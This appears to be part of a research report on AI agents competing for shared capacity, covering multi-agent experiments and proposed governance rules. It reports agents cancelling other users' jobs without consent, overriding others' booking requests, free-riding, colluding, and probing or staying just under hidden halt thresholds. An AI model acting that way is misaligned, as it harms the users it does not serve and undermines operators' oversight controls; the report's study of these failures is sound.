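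Giving agents more information about each other can also lower the group's total payoff. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six games, including a version of El Farol. They varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. In El Farol, agents tended to avoid choices they had seen others make, and the total payoff tended to fall as they saw more, though not steadily. In games where everyone gained from making the same choice, extra information helped or made little difference. The experiment used only one model, with 12 runs for each setting.

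Models may be more easily influenced than people in other situations too. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents that could see others' recommendations moved much further from their independent judgement than people had in an earlier experiment with music downloads. Reasoning models moved less than other models. The comparison with people is rough because the tasks differed. Neither task included options that became worse as they grew more popular.

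### Whether mixing models helps

The three main studies seem to disagree about diversity, partly because they varied different things. Johnson combined different models and blamed diversity for overload under scarcity, but his comparison does not support that conclusion. Mori and Johnson varied personalities, but their clearest results come from groups whose agents all had the same personality. The server study kept the model the same and varied the agents' inputs, and it provides the best evidence that differences help. Its two arrangements used the same prompts, so only the differences within each group can explain the gain.

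Johnson's study is the only one of the three that clearly mixed models from different developers in one group, and its models were tiny and old. Mori and Johnson used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say which ones played together. Johnson's later paper describes Mori and Johnson's three larger models as competing in "the same resource-competition game", which could mean one group or several groups playing by the same rules. Every group in the server study used copies of a single model.

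Nobody has yet shown how current models from rival vendors would share a resource in this kind of experiment. Comparisons of models tested separately give mixed evidence. When Sol and the Gemini Flash models received the same identifiers, they made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. If their agents competed for a table and all used the same booking reference this way, having two vendors would do little to spread out their requests.

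Different models can respond to the same information in opposite ways. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) placed 17 agents on a circle and let each move forward, move back or stay after reading a description of where the others were. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered in one place in every run where their moves drew them together if the description was a short numerical summary, but never if it was a histogram. When each move covered a larger distance, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents gathered in all six runs with either kind of histogram and in none with the summary. A status page that makes one vendor's agents crowd together might therefore leave another's spread out, and changing the page's format could reverse which vendor's agents crowd.

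## Experiments in which each user has a separate agent

Most of the agents that crowded onto one server or one road could not send messages, and all had the same goal. Real users' needs often differ, as when one researcher needs a job finished tonight and another can wait until Friday. Agents that can message each other could agree on who goes first, but in experiments they often fail to do so.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

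Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared three ways of serving several people who share a resource.

- A coordinator is a single agent that receives every user's request.
- In a talking team, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another.
- In a silent team, each user has a separate agent, but the agents cannot send messages.

The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings, and usually ran each one 20 times.

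| Setting | What the users share | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | An overnight allowance for AI jobs | 25 |
| Clinic | A fully booked appointment calendar | 24 |
| Group bookings | A food order, restaurant reservation or trip | 25 |
| Merge queue | Computers that test software changes before a release | 3 |

The experiments used five models: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. Only the token budget and clinic experiments involved all five.

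### The overnight token budget

In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs waiting and a shared allowance of 100 million tokens.

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 product tests | 72 million | Executives will use the results on Monday to decide on a launch |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
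| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as you need |
| Rosa | 1 two-stage build | 90 million | Friday is fine |

The jobs need 288 million tokens in total. One sensible plan would run all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, which would take 99 million. But every job starts automatically, and at their planned speeds the jobs use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the allowance runs out after a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's 90 jobs take 15 hours each, so if nobody stops any jobs, none of those 90 finishes.

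Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best achievable total. The agents had to infer each job's importance from what users wrote.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Talking team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

With Opus 5, messages closed about 40% of the gap between the silent team and the coordinator, and with Sonnet 5 they closed a third of it. The coordinator beat the talking team in most scenarios with every model, from 18 of 25 with Qwen3.8-max to all 22 usable scenarios with Opus 5. The researchers assigned the jobs' values themselves, but using other values that kept the same order of priority hardly changed these counts.

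Even the coordinators fell well short of the best plan, probably in part because they budgeted poorly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, found a similar weakness in models that worked alone and had to divide one budget among six problems. They used each model's results on the separate problems to calculate the best way to divide the budget. In 71 of 72 comparisons, the models scored lower than they would have with that division, although it was calculated with hindsight.

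Agents were less likely to act in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In 96% of runs with 16 GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent tried to change a job during the last third of the night.

Paliskara and colleagues linked the lower scores of larger teams to low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished. They think no agent took responsibility for the budget as a whole. The larger teams also had different jobs, so team size may not explain the entire decline.

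### Stopping other users' jobs

The budget system let any agent cancel or pause any job, and recorded which agent did so. Depending on the model, GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. These counts exclude cases where the agent told the owner afterwards. Sonnet 5 itself judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

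Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference may have raised the scores, because some jobs have to stop for others to finish. But agents that interfere may also be more active in other ways, which could explain the difference.

Suppose Nadia's agent cancels Rosa's build. Rosa can wait until Friday, so she loses little, and the 90 million tokens she would have used can go to urgent work. A coordinator would probably cancel the same job. But Rosa has asked the coordinator to act for her, and it has read her request. Nadia's agent has read only Nadia's request and has just as much reason to cancel Viktor's experiments, which he needs for his paper.

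The group score does not reflect this difference. It rises whenever the jobs that finish are worth more than the jobs an agent stopped, even if one user gets nothing and never agreed to the sacrifice. Opus 5, which left other users' jobs alone, also spread results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did.

Interference could also escalate. If Viktor's agent expects Nadia's agent to cancel his jobs, it has reason to cancel hers first. Each run covered only one night, so the experiment could not show whether agents would retaliate on later nights.

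An operator could prevent all this by letting only owners stop their jobs. But then low-priority jobs would keep using tokens until their owners agreed to stop them, unless each user had a quota or paid for what they used.

### Messages in the clinic

In the clinic, urgent patients call during the morning, and an agent must move a routine appointment to fit each of them in. A run succeeds for an urgent patient if the patient gets an appointment before a medical deadline and the person whose appointment was moved gets a new one. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 agents.

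In half the scenarios, the patient explains everything in one call, and in the other half, the facts are spread across several calls. For example, Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls to postpone next week's blood test. Later his daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has started an antibiotic. Together, the two calls mean that he needs the blood test today.

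| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: talking team | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: talking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The comparison somewhat favours coordinators, because the researchers chose scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time. They did this to make sure the task itself was not too hard.

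Letting agents talk did not generally help. In the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5's silent team succeeded with 81.0% of urgent patients and its talking team with 69.5%. Qwen3.8-max's silent team also did better, and only GPT-5.6-terra's silent team did worse than its talking team. Silent agents could still share information through patients' records and the calendar, an option agents did not have in the token-budget setting.

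That explains why silence did little harm, but not why it helped Opus 5. Perhaps sending a message ended an agent's turn, so an agent that consulted a colleague first could leave a patient without an appointment. However, Opus 5 later improved about as much with instructions that did not restrict messages as with instructions that did.

Missing information was not the main problem for Opus 5 either. In 80% of the cases where the facts arrived in several calls and the team failed a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. The agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

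### Requests that arrive too late

In the group bookings, one user makes a special request that affects what the others can have. In one booking, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks his colleagues not to spend their $92 dinner budget on an expensive gluten-free meal for him, because two side dishes are enough. The order that follows his wishes costs $91.90.

Opus 5 coordinators honoured such requests in 88% of runs, compared with 44% for Opus 5 talking teams. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 37%. Silent teams rarely honoured them.

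In talking teams, another agent had sent the request to the agent that made the booking in 94% to 99% of completed bookings. But messages were delivered only after the recipient had finished its current turn, and the request arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents that had received the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that had not.

Opus 5 agents also showed less restraint here than with the token budget. In 64.5% of runs, at least one of them changed another user's part of the booking in a way that went against the special request. It almost always did so before hearing from that user's agent.

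### Team leads, procedures and a check for unread messages

Paliskara and colleagues tried different remedies in each setting, using only the two Claude models. In the token-budget setting, they added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, while in others it gave advice that users had told their agents to follow. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

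When told to rank jobs strictly by value, the leads outperformed coordinators in groups of four and eight users. But the researchers had also told the leads to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinators were told only to do their best for everyone. The researchers excluded many Sonnet 5 runs because of technical errors, including 121 of 200 runs in one four-user test.

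| Setting and remedy | Opus 5, before and after | Sonnet 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic: three explicit instructions about booking | 70.5% → 95.3% | 65.3% → 91.8% |
| Merge queue: a lead, a priority order and an instruction to drop the last change | 81% → 97% | 78% → 97% |
| Group bookings: only a lead can place the order | 45.5% → 47.4% | 30.3% → 29.4% |
| Group bookings: no order while messages are unread | 45.5% → 73.1% | 30.3% → 62.3% |

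The figures for group bookings come from repeating runs that had failed. Simply repeating them without any change produced the "before" figures.

In the clinic, agents had instructions to check the day's booked appointments before offering an alternative, to act on what another caller said about a patient, and to book before ending the call. Teams with these instructions did better than coordinators, which had scored 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5, but the coordinators had not received the instructions.

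A lead did not always help. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead without further guidance lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38% and Sonnet 5's from 55% to 44%. Opus 5 agents with a priority order and no lead reached 97% in the same scenario. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the priority order, in which a person had already decided whose work could wait.

Written rules were also less effective than a check built into the booking system. When the researchers told agents in group bookings not to change other people's items without permission, Opus 5 teams honoured the special request in 58% of runs, up from 44%. But in 73% of runs, an agent made at least one change that went against the request.

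### Deadlock over two resources

Agents can also block one another without using anything up. Suppose one agent has reserved the last hotel room and is waiting for the last seat on a flight, while another has reserved the seat and is waiting for the room. If neither gives up its reservation, neither traveller gets a trip. Computer scientists call this a deadlock.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested language models on a classic version of the problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat.

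| Five agents acting at the same time | Runs that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% |

With only 20 to 30 runs per model, GPT-5.2's result is not clearly different from random choice, but the other models did worse than chance.

The researchers then tested remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages before each move left the deadlock rate at 86.7%, while three rounds reduced it to zero. With one round, the agents announce their plans at the same time and then have to act, so they cannot settle conflicts first.

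A simple rule also eliminated deadlock. Agents with even numbers reached for the right fork first, and agents with odd numbers for the left. Many pairs of neighbours therefore reached for the same fork first, and the agent that failed to get it held nothing, which left its other fork free. The rule needed no messages and led to more meals than three rounds of discussion, which required four to five times as many calls to the model.

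### Depletion of a shared fishery

Some resources, unlike tokens and appointments, grow back if users leave enough. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can preserve such a resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double each month, up to that limit, and the agents can talk after each catch.

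If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so each agent catches 120 tons in a year. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40. The agents catch all of the remaining fish in the third month, for a total of 32 tons each.

The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and eight of the 13 models in the main results never did. Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. Adding a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit lowered GPT-4o's success rate to 33.3%. Results improved significantly when agents were given a sentence explaining what would happen if everyone took too much.

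Letting agents govern themselves does not reliably solve the problem. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could write and enforce their own rules, including penalties and expulsion. Self-government raised the share of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no such advantage when there were too few to feed everyone.

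Better reasoning does not reliably solve the problem either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models were more likely than other models to benefit from a shared fund without contributing, and to let others bear the cost of punishing offenders.

### Agents from separate vendors

Paliskara and colleagues reported results for one model at a time and described no team that mixed models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also uses GovSim, explains that researchers avoid mixing models because differences in ability might lead some agents to take charge, defer to others or exploit them. Agents from rival vendors could behave in any of these ways.

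One exception is a small test by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They grouped DeepSeek-V3, which preserved the fishery well on its own, with OpenAI's weaker GPT-4o-mini, and concluded that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave similarly. But these agents did not work for separate customers, so the test provides little evidence about vendors whose customers compete.

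Nobody has tested an Opus 5 agent that never stops other users' jobs alongside a GPT agent that does, but the token-budget results suggest that if the two shared a budget, the Claude user's jobs would be the ones at risk. That user would be worse off because of their agent's restraint, just as a TCP sender gets less bandwidth when it slows down and its neighbour does not.

A coordinator might prevent such conflicts, but competing firms may have nobody with the authority to appoint one. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that even a team lead is not always available when agents end up sharing a resource without anyone having planned it. Firms might also reject a coordinator if one were available. It would need to know which of their projects were urgent, and they may not want a rival to learn that. A coordinator run by one vendor could also favour that vendor's customers.

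It would also depend on honest requests. Rosa admitted that Friday was fine, which made it easy to decide which job to drop. Rival companies would have reason to exaggerate, but no user in the experiments did so.

Some of the other remedies require less trust. A booking site can refuse bookings from any vendor's agent that has unread messages, and it can require every agent to reserve two resources in the same order. These measures do not require firms to reveal their plans, but they also do not establish whose request to refuse when there is not enough for everyone.

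## Rules proposed for agents that share infrastructure

Researchers have proposed several sets of rules for deciding whose requests to refuse when rival agents want more than a service can supply. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Australian study that described the exhausted pool of API credits, covers shared capacity in the most detail.

Alistair Reid and four colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for Australia's industry department, which released it on 10 August 2026. It was the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. The report lists ways in which groups of agents can fail and identifies who could act on each. It is not binding and makes no policy recommendations.

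### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust between agents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation, for every agent | It deployed them all | A firm's own coding agents |
| Federated | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that sets terms | The shared rules bind all the owners | Sellers' pricing agents on an online marketplace |
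| Open | Nobody with authority over all the agents | Each must verify the other or do without trust | A personal agent visiting unfamiliar websites |

HIVEMIND, which schedules one owner's coding agents, belongs in the singular tier.

An organisation can leave the singular tier without changing its own software. For example, an airline might build an agent to answer passengers' questions and test it with people. If a passenger then sends an agent to ask the questions, the airline has a system of two agents and controls only one. Reid and colleagues also describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a few competitors. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers are competing for scarce slots, and the test results are no longer a good guide to how the agent will perform.

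### Shared resources under agreed rules

The framework discusses shared resource failure mainly in the federated tier. Besides API credits, its examples include agents that trade energy or manage a grid while drawing on the same reservoir or transmission line. Reid and colleagues think language models are particularly prone to this failure because they may overlook the need to conserve a resource unless their instructions mention it. An agent that sees others taking too much may also take more while it can.

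They argue that greedier rivals out-compete organisations that show restraint, and the fishery experiment with a selfish newcomer gives this some support. The argument is weaker where restraint also helps the agent that practises it, as slow start did on the Internet, or where the operator guarantees each user a share.

The framework therefore relies on four controls that the participants' agreement or the platform would impose.

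- **Usage limits:** The agreement requires each organisation to cap its agents' use or give them explicit conservation goals. Somebody then has to check that the organisations comply.
- **Joint testing:** Participants run their agents together in a simulation. This can reveal failures that no company would find alone, but only if rivals bring the agents they really intend to use.
- **Pricing or rationing:** The platform charges for the resource or sets quotas, so an agent can't simply take what it wants.
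- **Automatic halts:** When total use passes a threshold, the platform slows or limits requests, and in the worst case it pauses the whole system.

Pricing and rationing need the least cooperation because the platform can apply them to every request without inspecting any agent. Reid and colleagues present all four as options and leave organisations to weigh the drawbacks.

The proposals treat correlated behaviour as a separate failure. Suppose thousands of households use agents to choose an energy supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it. The surge in demand leads the supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. One suggested remedy is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would give suppliers and regulators time to respond. But if every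 agent waits the same amount of time, they will still all switch at once. Random delays would spread the switches out, just as jitter spreads out retried network requests.

### Who can act in open environments

On the open web, an organisation can still restrict its own agents to narrow tasks, cap their actions and spending, and have them treat every unfamiliar agent as potentially hostile. These measures limit the harm to and from its agents, but they can't make anyone else's agents leave capacity for others.

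Organisations can also voluntarily adopt common standards so that their agents can recognise one another. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because it has several independent authorities instead of one. Its weakness is incomplete coverage, because a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but somebody who runs an agent on a home computer has no comparable issuer. Let's Encrypt largely solved a similar problem for websites by issuing security certificates automatically and free of charge, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents.

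No one is responsible for some tasks, such as stopping a failure that spreads across several marketplaces. No single operator can stop such a failure, and operators have no forum in which to arrange a joint halt. It is also unclear what legal protection they would have after interrupting other people's business. US share trading avoids this problem because the same halt rules bind every exchange.

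The owner of a single service, such as a booking site, cannot govern the agents that visit, but can refuse their requests. The owner can also make agents log in and accept the service's terms, which moves them into the federated tier. Reid and colleagues likewise put trusted customers who have accepted a business's terms in the federated tier, and unauthenticated ones in the open tier. The owner can therefore handle many overloads alone, but has no control over where rejected agents go next.

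### Hidden or published thresholds

Reid and colleagues advise platforms to hide the conditions that trigger a halt, so that agents cannot game them. Their framework draws on *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues. The paper predicts that advanced agents will keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions to avoid a circuit breaker. It recommends secret triggers that change over time, and compares them to financial audits.

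Stock exchanges publish their thresholds for halts, which can produce the magnet effect, a rush to sell before prices reach the limit.

Hiding the threshold would spread out this rush but not remove it. Suppose traders know only that a halt will come after a fall of between 5% and 10%, with every point in that range equally likely. When prices have fallen 5%, the chance of a halt within the next percentage point is one in five. If the fall reaches 8% without a halt, the chance is one in two, and at 9% a halt within the next point is certain. Traders who fear losing access would have more and more reason to sell as prices fell.

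Agents may also discover a hidden limit by testing it. If a site secretly limits each account to between 1 and 1,024 requests a minute, an agent can find the exact number in ten tests by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. A large vendor can divide the tests among many accounts and share the answer with all its agents, so it can find the limit faster than a small vendor. Changing the limit frequently would make it harder for both to find, but would also make planning harder for agents that want to comply.

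Those agents need at least a clear signal that a request has been refused. TCP treats lost packets as that signal, but GitHub's software failed to back off in May 2026 because it did not recognise the response from an internal limit.

Secret thresholds also make it harder to check whether a platform applies its rules fairly. A platform that runs its own agents could set thresholds that suit them, or design the agents around limits that competitors have to guess. The Australian framework does not address this conflict of interest and treats a platform's agents like any other participant's. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes independent overseers with powers to investigate, who could inspect the thresholds without publishing them.

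It makes sense to publish limits that divide capacity but keep secret the thresholds that trigger investigations of misconduct. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and allows each of ten agents to send 100. An agent that stays just under the limit by sending 99 is doing what the operator wants. But if an exchange investigates anyone who sends 100 orders a second, a manipulator who knows this can send 99 and escape attention.

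The Australian advice concerns thresholds for total use, which are harder to classify. If agents know that a pause will begin when total requests reach 1,000, each has reason to hurry as the total approaches that number. Hiding the threshold weakens this incentive, and giving each agent its own share largely removes it.

### Identity, separate channels and commitments

Per-user quotas require the operator to know whom each agent acts for, which can be hard to find out. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. If those people ran all the agents, they had an average of about 88 each.

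*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed "identity binding", which would link an agent to a person or company. A trusted intermediary would verify the owner's identity and could keep it private unless, for example, somebody needed it for legal action. This would identify more than the signatures web agents use, which may identify only the vendor. It would also create a store of personal information that thieves could steal, and Chan and colleagues do not think every use of agents should require identity binding.

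They also proposed separate channels for agents, such as a dedicated interface or block of internet addresses. During an overload, a service could close the agents' channel and keep serving people. GitHub's separate servers for signed-out users gave signed-in users similar protection in June 2026.

Agents would have to choose to use the separate channel, so Chan and colleagues suggested giving it higher rate limits than the channel for people. They warned that this might be urgent. In 2025, agents still struggled with websites designed for people, which gave them a reason to use a simpler interface, but that reason would disappear as agents improved.

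Their third relevant proposal is a commitment device, a mechanism that makes a promise enforceable. In the earlier commons example, a request is worth 1 to its sender and causes harm of 2, spread evenly over five agents. If all five send one, each ends up with −1. Suppose they can sign a contract to hold back.

| Contract | What happens | Result for each signer | Result for the fifth agent |
|---|---|---|---|
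| Takes effect only if all five sign | All five sign and hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Takes effect only if all five sign | The fifth refuses, so all send | −1 | −1 |
| Takes effect if four sign | The fifth refuses and sends alone | −0.4 | +0.6 |

If a contract limiting use of a shared resource takes effect only when every agent signs, no agent has a reason to refuse, because it can't benefit from the others' restraint without signing. If only four of five agents must sign, the fifth can benefit without limiting its own use. Five companies sharing a server might all sign, but a public website can't get every agent's signature because new agents keep arriving.

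Commitments can also harm outsiders. Advertisers' agents could use the same kind of contract to keep their bids low. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure between agents: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A tool that reduces miscoordination can make collusion easier. Exchanging messages eventually ended the deadlock over forks, but it also helped sellers collude in simulated markets.

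### Markets, taxes and deposits for agents

A market could let agents settle priorities without anybody judging whose need is greater. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two agents trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One lets the other have the booking in return for payment in a special currency, which it can spend on something its user wants more.

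Suppose the room is worth 30 credits to Ana and 50 to Ben. If Ben's agent pays Ana's agent 40 credits to withdraw, Ana is 10 credits better off than if she had taken the room for free, and Ben is 10 better off than if he had gone without it. But an agent could request a room its user doesn't want, just to collect a payment for withdrawing. Tomašev and colleagues also cite preliminary research in which more capable agents negotiated better deals, so such a market could favour people who can afford the best agents.

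A separate currency might also help keep a crash among agents from spreading to the wider economy. But the separation could only be partial, because hotels and restaurants need ordinary money. It would also require cooperation, since no single company controls how closely agents' markets connect with the rest of the economy.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by some of the same researchers, proposes charging agents for the harm they cause others. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a higher fee if 95% of the text duplicated existing entries, because duplicates make searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that duplication is sometimes useful, so setting the fee would require a good estimate of each addition's value.

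They also suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents to discourage floods of requests. Experience with such charges is mixed. Base's minimum price seems to have reduced spam from bots, but message charges on Canadian stock trading were followed by a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

For high-stakes tasks, an agent could be required to deposit money, which it would lose if an independent overseer found malicious or negligent behaviour. This would do little about ordinary contention, in which nobody has misbehaved.

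The paper's circuit breaker would first impose rate limits or higher fees on particular agents, and would pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. Full activity would resume once overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 was too short for such an investigation, and a restaurant site that stayed closed while overseers investigated could miss an evening's bookings.

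Tomašev and colleagues wrote these proposals mainly for future networks of agents whose combined abilities might amount to artificial general intelligence. They say many of the measures are not yet fully developed, so the proposals are closer to a research agenda than to rules a booking site could adopt now.

### Official standards and law

Official work deals mostly with the safety, security and identity of individual systems, and less with how rival agents should divide capacity.

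| Measure | Relevance to shared capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires high-risk systems to cope with errors arising from interaction with other systems | Binding, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Treats harmful interaction between AI systems as a possible source of serious risk | Voluntary |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Covers agents' identity, security and common protocols | Voluntary standards, in development |
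| HTTP status code 429 | Tells a sender that it has made too many requests | Published standard, voluntary |
| RateLimit header fields | Would tell a sender how much of its quota remains | Draft in 2025 |

The EU AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category. Its strictest duties apply to systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment and the safe operation of critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. That could cover an agent that helps operate an electricity grid, but not one that books restaurants. The requirement also applies to each system separately, so ten agents could overload a service without any of their providers breaking the rule.

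Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identifiers could help meet this duty. But the duty does not give a website the right to know which company's agent is visiting.

The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. For the models with the most serious risks, it lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that providers should consider. These are the three failures that Hammond and colleagues distinguish.

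In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its announced aims were to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Reliably identifying agents would help a service enforce quotas, but the announcement included no proposal for how to set them.

Internet standards address the everyday problem of overload most directly. Since 2012, a server has been able to use status code 429 to refuse excess requests and specify how long the sender should wait. The IETF's draft RateLimit fields would also let servers warn senders before refusing their requests. An agent told that it had 20 requests left for the next 40 seconds could send one every two seconds instead of all 20 at once. The draft would not require servers to send this information or agents to act on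 it. Unlike an approach that hides thresholds, it discloses limits to help cooperative agents stay within them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with no legal force, lists infrastructure for agents as a priority. It describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature than the protocols that let agents communicate.

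Financial markets already have binding halts and brokers' checks, and the Bank of England is studying whether AI agents need additional safeguards.

### The case against new rules

Platform owners already have good reasons to ration capacity. GitHub loses customers when it has an outage, and excessive crawling costs Wikimedia money. GitHub, Wikimedia, Anthropic and Base all introduced or tightened limits without waiting for a law on AI agents. An owner can change a limit within hours of seeing its effects, while a regulation may take years to amend.

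Common rules may also favour large vendors. If every vendor needs a $50,000 certificate, a company with ten million users pays half a cent per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $5. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want disclosure rules to take account of a company's size. They also warn that powerful interests could capture the central systems that enforce the rules.

Large companies also have an advantage in setting technical standards, because a protocol becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. Chan and colleagues note that many large businesses were partners when Google introduced its protocol for communication between agents. They also warn that a company that depends on advertising might design a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block advertisements.

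Certification may not even identify the best-behaved vendors. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

A platform has an incentive to prevent only the harm it suffers itself. An advertising platform can earn more when autobidders waste their customers' money, and a marketplace may have little reason to prevent a surge in agent traffic that moves to its competitors. A platform with its own agent could also ration capacity in a way that disadvantages rival agents. Letting each platform ration its own capacity does not solve these problems, but a common quota for every service is not necessary either. A narrower rule could require platforms to say clearly when they refuse a request and to apply the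 same limits to their own agents as to others', while letting each platform decide how much capacity to offer.
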